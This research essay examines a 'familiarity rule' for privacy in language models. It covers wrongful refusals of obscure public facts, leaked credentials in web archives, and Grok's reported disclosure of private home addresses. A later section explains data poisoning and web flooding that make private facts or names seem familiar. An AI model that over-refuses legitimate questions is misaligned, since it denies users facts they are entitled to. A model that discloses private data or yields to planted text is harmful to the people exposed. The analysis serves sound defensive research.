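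One copyright safeguard shows how a filter can have this side effect. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) keeps a large model's output close to that of a much smaller model, which is less likely to have memorized rare entities. As the researchers loosened this constraint in tests on biographies written with Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy recovered quickly for frequently mentioned people. It improved more slowly for rarely mentioned people and levelled off lower, partly because Llama itself was unreliable about them.

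### Facts a model stores but rarely states

Wrongful refusals would be a smaller problem if weak recall usually meant that the model had no correct answer to give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found that models often hold more than they express. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured how well a scoring method ranked the answers:

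K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

The researchers calculated K for scores based on the model's output probabilities and for a simple classifier trained to recognize correct answers from the model's internal activations. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. Output probability ranked the correct answer higher in three of them, for a K of 0.375, and the classifier did so in all eight.

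On average, K was 40% higher for the classifier than for the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A familiarity rule based on output probability would withhold "Volvo" and disclose "BMW". A developer with access to the activations could do better, but only for answers the model generates. Choosing the answer the classifier scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the samples, accuracy reached 32.0%, which shows how much knowledge the models stored but did not produce.

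The models in that study were small, but *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in much larger ones. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it that varied in wording and direction. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% directly.

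Most of the difference between rare and popular facts was in recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting the model reason in writing before answering raised those figures by 20.1 and 11.3 percentage points. A developer who measured recall confidence before this reasoning would therefore withhold many rare facts that the model could recall after it. Storage rates are probably much lower for council minutes than for Wikipedia, which developers are likely to prioritise in training.

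### Obscure facts that nobody is hiding

A minor state law on who must repair a shared fence is public in almost every sense. A legislature enacted it, an official website publishes it, and citizens must obey it. But few people write about it, so a model may recall it poorly. Recall may also depend on whether the user asks what a particular section requires or which section covers fences. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when it reversed the order. With multiple-choice questions, the reversed versions were no harder. The familiarity score for the fence law could therefore fall below t for one question and above it for the other, although the law is equally public.

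A model may know that a small town has a river and a football team, but it often won't know the figures in the council minutes, such as what the council paid for a new drain. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test on US counties in which accuracy was 56.8% on narrative questions and under 15.5% on numerical ones. Li likewise found that towns' founding dates were harder than expected given the towns' prominence. Most text about a town is about things like weather and sport, and the founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page.

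For old technical results, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, provide a formula. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, checked whether the references were real and relevant, and fitted the scores of 16 models to this curve:

quality = σ(1.48·log₁₀P + 0.46·log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Having a tenth as many publications on a topic lowers the sum in brackets by 0.46. To make up for that, a model needs about twice as many parameters, since 10^(0.46/1.48) ≈ 2.

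The curve explains about 60% of the variation in scores, and publication counts are only a proxy for exposure. Within a topic, models also tended to recall highly cited papers. Half of the papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had at least 2,419 citations, and half of those that the 405-billion-parameter version recalled correctly had at least 806. An engineer might need a 1970s soil measurement that only forty papers cite, which is well below both numbers.

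An event just before the training cutoff becomes more public after the model has stopped learning. Suppose a bridge collapses a week before the developer finishes collecting text. The training text contains only a few early reports. By the time a user asks, months of coverage may have made the collapse widely known, but the model's familiarity still reflects the first week. In Li's results, the average recognition rate was 26% for entities founded since 2000 and 40% for those founded between 1900 and 1950, which suggests that coverage takes years to build up. In the Hubble experiment, models remembered texts from late in training better, but that would help here only if the developer trained on the newest text last.

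### Who bears the cost

Facts about some countries are obscure to models even when a government publishes them. Afolabi and colleagues had native speakers of Nigerian languages write 100 questions about national population and health statistics, such as fertility rates. They asked eight models these questions about Nigeria, the UK and the US in five languages. In English, average accuracy was about 50% for the US, 49% for the UK and 20% for Nigeria. The strongest models scored 66 to 79% on the UK and US questions, but none exceeded 31% on the Nigerian ones in any language.

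Afolabi and colleagues think accuracy on the statistics is low because the figures are in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly running prose. The age of the data made little difference, with accuracy at 9.2% for questions on the 2006 census and 8.6% for those on a 2024 survey. Claude Opus 5 showed the same pattern across all 54 African countries, with 96% accuracy on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. A developer who tested the familiarity rule on capitals and presidents would see few wrongful refusals, but a health researcher in Chad who asked for statistics could get them often.

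The language of the question matters too. When the researchers asked about the UK and the US in Yorùbá, average accuracy fell from about 50% to 27%. All eight models correctly gave the age range of the women interviewed in the 2024 Nigerian survey (15 to 49) when asked in English, but only four did in Yorùbá. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) cites similar findings that even leading models struggle to retrieve a fact in a language other than the one it was written in. If confidence falls along with accuracy, a model following the rule would give a British birth rate to an English speaker but withhold it from a Yorùbá speaker.

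The rule would cause only part of this disadvantage. Letting the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language changed average accuracy by less than two points, so Afolabi and colleagues conclude that most of the Nigerian figures are missing from the models. Some doubt remains, because models can store facts that they fail to recall, and the researchers did not prompt them with the original reports. Even if most of the figures are missing, the models probably remember the remaining few only weakly, so a threshold would withhold those first.

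Models are also less likely to recognize people with common names. After controlling for citations, Li found that models recognized 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian surnames, compared with 44.6% of those with distinctive names. Some caution is justified because a model can more easily describe the wrong person when the name is common. But a familiarity threshold would also block correct answers about these researchers' published work more often.

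Frequent refusals may also make users stop trusting the model. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that people may read an occasional refusal as caution but repeated ones as incompetence. A student asking about French presidents would get few refusals and could take them as caution, while a student asking about Nigerian districts would get them constantly.

### Whether larger models solve the problem

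Defenders of the rule can reply that this group of facts is shrinking as models get larger. In Li's test, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Calderon and colleagues found that the share of Wikipedia facts a model failed to store fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version. If this continues, models using a fixed threshold will withhold fewer public facts.

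However, progress is slow for the rarest facts. In Smith and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million publications, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the dropout topic. These figures may overstate the problem for moderately rare topics, since DeepSeek's scores across all 24 topics were almost unrelated to the number of publications.

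Better training does not always lead to more answers either. Li found no clear improvement in factual recall between 2023 and 2026 among models with the same number of parameters. A newer model can also refuse more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of fifth-tier questions, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85%, and overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 51.1%. Li considers it plausible but unproven that Claude Sonnet 4 still had the answers. The comparison shows how much correct information a cautious model may withhold, although Claude Sonnet 4 was not applying a familiarity rule for privacy.

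The main weakness in the reply is that larger models also remember more rare private facts, as the Hubble results on model size would suggest. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that larger fine-tuned models reproduced more personal data in total, although the design of the model mattered too. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that word-for-word repetition of personal details increased with model size, mainly for email and IP addresses. Models repeated phone numbers much less often, and size made no clear difference. For phone numbers, larger models might therefore help the rule by strengthening public memories faster than private ones.

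For most other details, using a larger model doesn't make the rule better at separating public from private information. Suppose the zoning chair's name and a patient's email address from a leaked list each appeared three times in the training text. Both may be familiar enough to a larger model to pass the threshold t. If the developer raises t to protect the patient, the model withholds the chair's name again.

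## Private facts the model knows well

Suppose the leaked list with the patient's email address had appeared on 300 pages instead of three. A threshold low enough to release the mayor's office number might then release the patient's address too. The familiarity rule fails here even if the model is right about how often it saw the address, because the number of copies doesn't show that they came from a leak.

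*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models with up to 1.5 billion parameters produced a sequence that occurred ten times in the training text about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that text a model saw fewer than four times in its main training poses no significant privacy risk. The strings that Carlini and colleagues extracted from single documents are exceptions. But if the claim is roughly right, the rule withholds rare private facts, which pose little risk because the model could seldom have produced them anyway, and releases the much-copied ones.

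### How private facts get copied

Software makes many of the copies. Programmers publish code on sites such as GitHub, where anyone can make a complete copy, or fork, of a public project. Other sites mirror whole collections of projects. If the original contains a password, so does every fork, and deleting the password from the original doesn't remove it from the forks. Making the original private may not help either. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks computer security threats, described how users of the AI assistant Copilot could retrieve files from projects that had been public only briefly.

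People also spread private facts on purpose. Criminals trade stolen customer databases, and the same records turn up in later collections of stolen data. Gossip spreads because it is unflattering, and each person who repeats it uses different words. When a newspaper reports that a singer's medical file has leaked, hundreds of other pages may repeat the diagnosis, including some that condemn the leak.

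Private correspondence can become a standard research dataset, as emails from the energy company Enron did. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022) describes one email in which an employee sent a colleague their wife's Social Security number to set up insurance. The wife did not work at Enron, but every copy of the dataset contains her number.

Chatbot conversations are a newer source. According to Mireshghallah and Li, by September 2025 the major providers all trained on consumers' conversations unless users opted out. If 200 employees paste the same confidential reorganization plan into a chatbot for a summary, the plan could be familiar to a later model even though it was never on the web.

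### Working passwords in a web archive

Credentials are easier to count than other private facts on the web because software can check whether each one still works. Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding exposed credentials, checked those in one month of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for training. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes the method. Despite the title, the company did not have access to DeepSeek's own training data.

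The archive, from December 2024, held 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages. Truffle Security searched it for strings that looked like credentials, tried each one on the service it belonged to, and counted only those the service accepted. The search found 11,908 working passwords, API keys (strings that a program sends to a service to identify its account) and other credentials, on 2.76 million pages. Each credential appeared on an average of at least 230 pages, although a few heavily copied keys probably account for many of those pages.

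About 63% of the credentials appeared on more than one page. In the most extreme case Leon reports, a single key for WalkScore, which rates how walkable neighbourhoods are, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Some software firms use the same key on all their clients' websites, so a shared template can copy it onto thousands of pages without any visitor noticing. The search also found nearly 1,500 different keys for Mailchimp, an email marketing service. Developers had written these keys into the visible code of web pages instead of keeping them on a server. An attacker could use such a key to send phishing emails in the owner's name.

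A private string can therefore have more copies than most public facts. Leon's search doesn't show that any model can reproduce these keys, since developers filter their data before training. Xiong and colleagues note that researchers don't know whether duplication affects memorization of code as much as prose. 37% of the credentials appeared on just one page, so a familiarity threshold would probably protect them.

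### Identity documents, résumés and contact details

Personal documents seem to be copied less than keys. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images that developers use to train image models. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and Social Security numbers in a random 0.1% of the collection. They also confirmed that 168 résumés and cover letters in this sample belonged to real people, which suggests that the whole collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. Some gave the birth dates of the applicant's children or the contact details of referees.

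Of the 168 documents, 20 had duplicates on image-hosting sites. In another case, a social media account in a person's name had posted a military document showing a Social Security number, and a second site held the same image, so deleting the post would not have removed both copies. The 148 documents with no known duplicates fit the familiarity rule better, because they would probably be unfamiliar to a model. But more than 20 documents may have had duplicates, since a 0.1% sample can miss copies elsewhere in the collection and the curators had already removed repeated links.

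Even when contact details are in the training text, many models rarely reproduce them. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three older multilingual models on contact details from the models' training data in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number and had it continue the text. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, produced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

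Most of those successes did not require memory. Luo and colleagues measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt by taking the longest string that appeared in both and dividing its length by the length of the answer. If a prompt contains the fax number 555-0143 and the answer is the phone number 555-0142, the first six of the seven digits match, for a score of 0.86. The model produced phone numbers only when this overlap was high, and its success rate for email addresses was close to zero when the overlap was low.

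*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* found a higher rate in Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter version, which reproduced 13.6% of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses exactly, although that test did not control for overlap. Neither result shows how often a model would reproduce a phone number that appears hundreds of times in its training data. Luo and colleagues' rates average over all the details in the web text, most of which probably occurred only a few times. Their findings are reassuring about a typical person's phone number, but less so about one that has spread widely.

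### Data brokers and the Grok test

Home addresses spread widely because companies make money from copying them. People-search brokers collect public records, link them to named individuals and sell the results online, often for a few dollars or less. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the privacy organization EPIC, describes how abusers have used these sites for decades to find and attack people. Several brokers can copy the same property deed, so one county filing can lead to many web pages.

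In December 2025 the technology site Futurism tested whether Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would give out home addresses. Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reports that the test covered 33 people who were not public figures. With prompts as short as a name and the word "address", Grok immediately gave ten correct current home addresses, seven former home addresses and four work addresses. In a dozen cases it gave details of other people, often with similar names. It refused outright once. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests.

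Live search probably explains much of this. Sherman points out that Futurism's screenshots show Grok crediting a data broker for some of the addresses, and a model answering from memory would not usually have a source to credit. Dupré also describes Grok as searching brokers' databases and comparing them with other public information. The test did not separate search from memory, so it is weak evidence about what Grok had memorized. If Grok looked the addresses up, a rule based on how well it remembered them would not have prevented the disclosure.

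Data brokers' pages could still make a person's address familiar to a model that answers from memory. The model might then favour an old address over the current one, since the old one has had more years to spread. A stalker might then arrive at the home of somebody unconnected to the person they were looking for.

Refusing to give the address may also do little good if the model explains where to find it. Gemini 3 Flash refused to give Sherman somebody's home address, but named several people-search sites when he asked where else he could find one. A model following the familiarity rule would also name these sites, because they are well known.

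### Secrets that many people share

Brown and colleagues question the idea behind premise 1, that information many people have shared is less sensitive than information few people have shared. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a disclosure respects privacy depends on who receives the information and in what setting.
2. A large group can share a secret, and its members may repeat it to one another many times.
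3. This repetition does not give anybody outside the group a right to know.
4. So there is no number k for which information that k people share is always safe to disclose.
5. References to a secret are spread over many people's messages, so protecting any one person's text does not protect the secret.

The first premise comes from contextual integrity. For the second and third, Brown and colleagues give the example of a company credit card. Employees may send each other its number constantly, but it remains just as private to outsiders. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, leaked documents about shell companies, for over a year before publishing. A model trained on their emails could have become very familiar with the names of suspects and sources while the investigation was still secret. Removing duplicate messages might not have prevented this, because the journalists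 would have discussed the same subject in different words.

The fifth premise is about text that refers to a secret indirectly. Suppose Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced, Bob asks who will have custody of the children, and Bob later texts Charlie about the divorce. Even if everything Alice wrote is deleted, Bob's message to Charlie and his question about custody still reveal the divorce, though the question never mentions it.

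This is a problem for differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much any single record can affect a model. A method A satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, adding one record can make any outcome at most 1.11 times as likely. But if k records contain the same secret, the limit becomes e^(kε). With 50 records it is e⁵, or about 148, which guarantees very little. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that actual leakage is often well below the guaranteed limit. Still, the protection is weakest for the secrets that appear in the most records, which are also the ones a model following a familiarity rule would disclose.

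A defender of the rule can accept all five premises. Repetition can still be useful evidence even if no value of k is always safe, and premise 1 claims only that facts with many copies are mostly public. Most of Brown and colleagues' examples also come from private channels. A secret kept by 300 journalists leaves no pages for a web crawler to collect. The objection therefore matters most when the training data includes emails, chats or leaked archives. Developers who train on users' conversations have such data, and the Enron emails show that private messages can also end up in public collections.

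Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people intended for the public. This would remove many of the private facts that a familiarity rule has to deal with. However, they concede that such text is hard to distinguish from text that is merely accessible, and the number of copies is little help.

### When the secret is already everywhere

The best reply to these examples is that withholding a widely copied fact achieves nothing, because it is no longer secret. This argument is stronger for some facts than for others.

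Familiarity is a poor guide to whether a model should disclose a working password or key. The WalkScore key was in the code of tens of thousands of web pages, but few people read that code, and Truffle Security needed twenty servers to search the archive. A model that supplied working keys on request would save an attacker that effort. Honest users would lose almost nothing if it refused, since they rarely need a stranger's password. Withholding a key also gives its owner time to cancel it, as Truffle Security helped companies do with several thousand keys. The model's familiarity with a key stays the same after the owner cancels it, even though repeating the key is then harmless.

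A password like "123456" is familiar because many people have chosen it, so it isn't a secret, and a model should be able to warn users against it. The fact that a particular person uses it for a particular account is still secret.

The reply is partly right about a home address listed on several data brokers' sites, because anyone who knows the resident's name can often buy it for a few dollars. But many curious or angry people won't bother to do that, so a chatbot that gives the address to everyone who asks adds harm, as with the old conviction in a paper file. The model also retains the address even if the resident persuades the brokers to remove it.

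A sealed conviction is harder to judge. Suppose 40 local news pages reported a woman's shoplifting conviction in 2009, and a court sealed the record in 2016 so that employers and landlords would no longer see it. The articles are still accurate, and a newspaper may have good reasons to keep them. But withholding the conviction can still protect her, because a landlord who runs an ordinary check will learn of it only if a search or a chatbot brings up the old articles. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, note that taking public information about people out of context can itself be a privacy risk. The sealing probably received much less coverage, so the training text would contain strong evidence of the conviction and little or none of the court's decision. If she ran for office, like Justice Blackmun's candidate, the number of copies would not settle whether voters should see the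 record either.

The reply is most convincing for a leaked state document that newspapers around the world have already published. Foreign governments have read it, and citizens need to discuss what it reveals. A model that refused to explain a well-known diplomatic cable would mainly keep information from people who had not read the newspapers. The government's refusal to confirm the document is a reason for the model to describe it as leaked, but only a weak reason not to discuss it.

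Even then, parts of the document may not be safe to repeat. Brown and colleagues observe that the findings of the Panama Papers investigation became public while the identities of the journalists' sources had to stay secret. A cable may likewise describe a bribe that the public should know about and name the clerk who reported it. If hundreds of sites posted the full text, the model could be equally familiar with the bribe and the clerk's name, but disclosing the name could get the clerk killed.

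### What deduplication does to the signal

Developers can reduce the number of copies before training by removing duplicates and near-duplicates, which is now standard practice according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models. *Merlin* (2026) cites exact duplication rates of 6.7% for the training set C4 and nearly 22% for another, ROOTS.

Removing repeated passages from training data greatly reduces how much of it models reproduce. Kandpal and colleagues compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on C4 and the other on a version of C4 without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. They generated a million samples from each and counted the distinct 400-character sequences that matched the training text. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212, and the other produced 68,090, about one twentieth as many.

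For the familiarity rule, deduplication changes what exposure measures. If software keeps one copy of each repeated passage, exposure in the training text depends on how many different passages contain a fact, not on how many pages do. The following invented numbers show how much this can matter:

| Fact | Pages on the web | Passages left after deduplication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mayor's office number, on pages with different text | 300 | 250 |
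| State law on fences, reprinted word for word | 300 | 1 |
| Leaked contact list, reposted word for word | 300 | 1 |
| Rumour about a neighbour, retold in different words | 300 | 300 |

Deduplication improves the rule's result for the leaked list, which the model would now probably withhold. But the model would also withhold the fence law, which is equally unfamiliar but as public as before. The rumour keeps all its copies and becomes the most familiar of the four. A developer interpreting a familiarity score therefore needs to know how the training text was deduplicated, as well as how widely each fact has spread.

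Short secrets can also survive deduplication. Software that looks for identical runs of 50 tokens will miss a 12-character password if the text around it differs from page to page, though it may catch the same password inside a long block of identical template code. Small changes also protect longer passages from removal. Shilov and colleagues found that 10% of duplicated sequences in the Pile had as many near-copies as exact copies, and they question whether exact deduplication effectively protects privacy.

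Deduplication also makes a strong memory harder to interpret. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the passages a model still reproduces after deduplication may be unusual in some way. If so, a strong memory in such a model would more often come from an odd passage that occurred only once. This would weaken the rule's inference from strong memory to many copies.

*Beyond the Black Box* describes SoftDedup, which gives repeated text less weight in training instead of deleting it. This could preserve some of the difference between common and rare facts. For instance, if a developer counted n copies as √n, 300 copies would count as about 17, still far more than one. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) uses a stricter method as a comparison, removing records that contain duplicate email addresses. A model trained on the remaining records might be no more familiar with a company's press office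 address that had been in hundreds of records than with a customer's private address that had been in one.

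## Making a fact look public by flooding the web

Deduplication deals mainly with copies that software and gossip produce by accident. An attacker who knows that a model follows the familiarity rule could also flood the web, deliberately publishing a text many times so that its content becomes familiar to a model trained on web data.

An attacker may flood the web with a secret because they want other people to hear it, or because they want the model to release something they have not published. The attack is pointless for somebody who only wants to learn the secret. To post the mayor's personal number on thousands of pages, an attacker must already have it, and once it is there, the attacker hardly needs a chatbot to expose it.

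### What an attacker could gain

Suppose a thief has a list of a clinic's patients. Posting it on obscure pages reaches few people, and the sites may soon remove it. But if a later model memorizes the list, it can disclose a patient's diagnosis to an employer long after the pages are gone. Users who know that the model discloses only facts it classifies as public may also take its answer as confirmation that the diagnosis is genuine, even though its only source is the thief's copies. The attack requires the thief to know the fact already. It exploits premise 1, because the copies make a private fact appear often, and premise 4, because the model then treats repeating the fact as harmless.

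Someone could also flood the web with a lie, which requires no knowledge of any secret. If thousands of pages falsely claimed that a schoolteacher lost her job for theft, the rule would let the model repeat this as common knowledge. Premise 1 is again the weak point, because it assumes that whatever occurs often is a fact. Plausible lies probably work best. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that attempts to implant false beliefs by training a model on invented documents sometimes fail, especially when the belief is implausible.

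The puzzle disappears when the attacker floods the web with something other than the fact they want. Suppose a stalker is looking for a woman's address, which appeared only twice in the training text. The stalker publishes hundreds of harmless pages describing her as a noted ceramicist. Her name becomes familiar, which in a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku weakens the default refusal to answer questions about her, and the model might then give the stalker her address. This exploits premise 3, because the signal responds to the name rather than the requested fact. The attack would fail against a rule that measured the familiarity of the address itself. Even without such a rule, a model with only a faint memory of the address might make one up.

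A flood of harmless text about a dangerous pathogen could also make the subject seem ordinary. A model that judged familiarity by subject might then answer a question about a detail it had rarely seen, even if the attacker didn't know that detail beforehand. Premise 3 fails as it does for the ceramicist, and premise 4 fails because a much-discussed subject can still be dangerous. Developers have some protection because they don't have to rely on familiarity. OpenAI's bar on actionable instructions, for example, applies however familiar the subject is.

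### How many documents it takes

Researchers have studied data poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data, for years. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues argued that outsiders could alter common training sources, including up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set. In 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that controlling 0.1% of the training data was enough to plant several kinds of bad behaviour. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, though, 0.1% is billions of tokens, more than most attackers could place.

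The number of documents may matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch at four sizes between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

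Souly and colleagues tested a response to a trigger phrase and did not measure familiarity or recall of a claim, but people sometimes misread the result as being about facts. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, for example, says that 250 documents are enough to get a piece of information into a model. Unlike most claims, a distinctive trigger also has almost no competing text in the training data. The experiment does show that a few hundred documents can have a specific effect on a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. I expect this to carry over best to names nearly as rare as the trigger, including those of many private people.

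The result also seems to conflict with the Hubble experiment, in which a model trained on more text needed more copies. The two findings are compatible if larger models learn more from each copy, because Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size and the amount of text together. A developer therefore can't assume that a growing training set will weaken the effect of flooding. In fine-tuning, adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes models trained on a fixed set of poisoned examples that taught them a persona. With up to 1,000 clean examples of the same kind, the models showed the persona at most 8.3% of the time, but with 20,000 they showed it more than 70% of the time. General instruction data did not have this effect, and the experiment tested a persona rather than familiarity with a fact.

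Two other lines of work come closer to manufactured familiarity. In the Hubble experiment, models memorized biographies of invented people. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes planting invented facts in a dataset so that its owner can later tell whether a model trained on it. The researchers used 25 differently worded 100-token documents for each fact, a number they based on studies of what models memorize.

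In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted ordinary claims, such as that one aircraft maker is better than its rival, without using a trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each model gave the planted preference a higher probability than its opposite. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model did so 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, the difference shrank, with rates of 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model retained more of the effect.

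Graf and colleagues measured preferences between famous companies, so their result doesn't settle what would happen to a familiarity score. Instruction tuning may change which statement a model favours without removing the familiarity that repetition produced. If so, the name or claim could still pass the threshold t after the preference had faded.

### Propaganda networks aimed at chatbots

Governments can publish on a scale that few other attackers could match. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), apparently to reach training data more than human readers. The American Sunlight Project, in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, calls this tactic "LLM grooming". An Israel-backed site that posed as a think tank also tried to influence chatbots, using technology designed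 to get them to cite its reports, according to Wullman (2026) in *124 reports in nine days*. It is unclear whether this worked.

Publishing many pages does not guarantee that a model learns their contents. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a web archive, rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, the openings of older propaganda articles. The model completed one article from the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta may have filtered that site out of the training data, or the archive may have held few copies of any one article.

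In the same audit, when given a company's name, the model reliably recalled the phone number and web address from press releases that public relations firms had distributed. These business details were meant to be public, but a private number in widely distributed text might become just as familiar to the model.

The best evidence that coordinated publishing affects memory comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a large open training set with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers then gave commercial models the first ten words of 1,000 distinctive phrases from the state's articles. The models completed between 3% and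 almost 10% of them, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the web. Because this tests memorization, it is closer to the familiarity rule than the trigger experiments are. But the state was addressing its citizens, and it had resources that somebody attacking a private person would not have.

### Flooding search results instead

Many reported cases of chatbots repeating planted claims involve search, which takes far less effort to manipulate than training data. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain describes posting one article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. A developer could hardly have trained and released a new model in that time, so the chatbots almost certainly found the claim through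 search.

Audits of the Pravda network mostly measure search too, and their results vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that 21 of 416 answers from four chatbots, or 5%, supported Kremlin disinformation. They criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They attribute chatbots' references to Pravda sites mainly to data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on such topics and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers.

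Most private people are also data voids. A page about a school caretaker may be the only one online, whereas a flood of claims about a senator has to compete with years of news coverage.

The two kinds of flooding differ in ways that matter for a defence:

| | Search results | Training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time before it can work | Hours or days | Until a developer trains and releases a new model |
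| Pages needed | Sometimes one | Unknown for familiarity; 250 for a trigger phrase |
| Source visible to the model | Usually | Usually not |
| Remedy | Block the site | Retrain, or try to weaken the effect with further training |
| Effect on the model's familiarity | None | Can raise it |

Search flooding defeats a rule that treats a fact as public if many search results repeat it. It does not directly defeat the familiarity rule, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Claims that a model learns in training may also be harder to correct. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models that had trained on 10,000 documents about a false fact resisted challenges better than models that had the fact only in their prompt.

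### Delay, filtering and deduplication

The delay before training gives a victim time to get pages removed and gives developers time to identify sites they should exclude, although removing a page does not remove a copy that an archive has already made. DFRLab could not test whether Llama had learned much from the Pravda network, because the model's training text ended in December 2023 and most of the articles came later. An attacker also has to wait for a model trained on later text to find out whether a flood worked.

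Filtering stops most planted text. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that text added to other people's pages, such as a comment, would reach a training set. They multiplied the share of pages that carry comments by the chance that software extracts the comment and the chance that the page survives filtering:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

This is about 0.13% of pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the training set they studied. They simulated the additions rather than posting them, and commercial developers may filter differently. Pages with genuine comments survived filtering only slightly more often (7.2%), so the filters were mostly removing low-quality pages rather than detecting manipulation.

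Deduplication made no difference in that test. It would reduce a flood of exact copies, but an attacker can have a language model reword each copy. Some developers have software rewrite their training text, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived the rewriting in Graf and colleagues' analysis.

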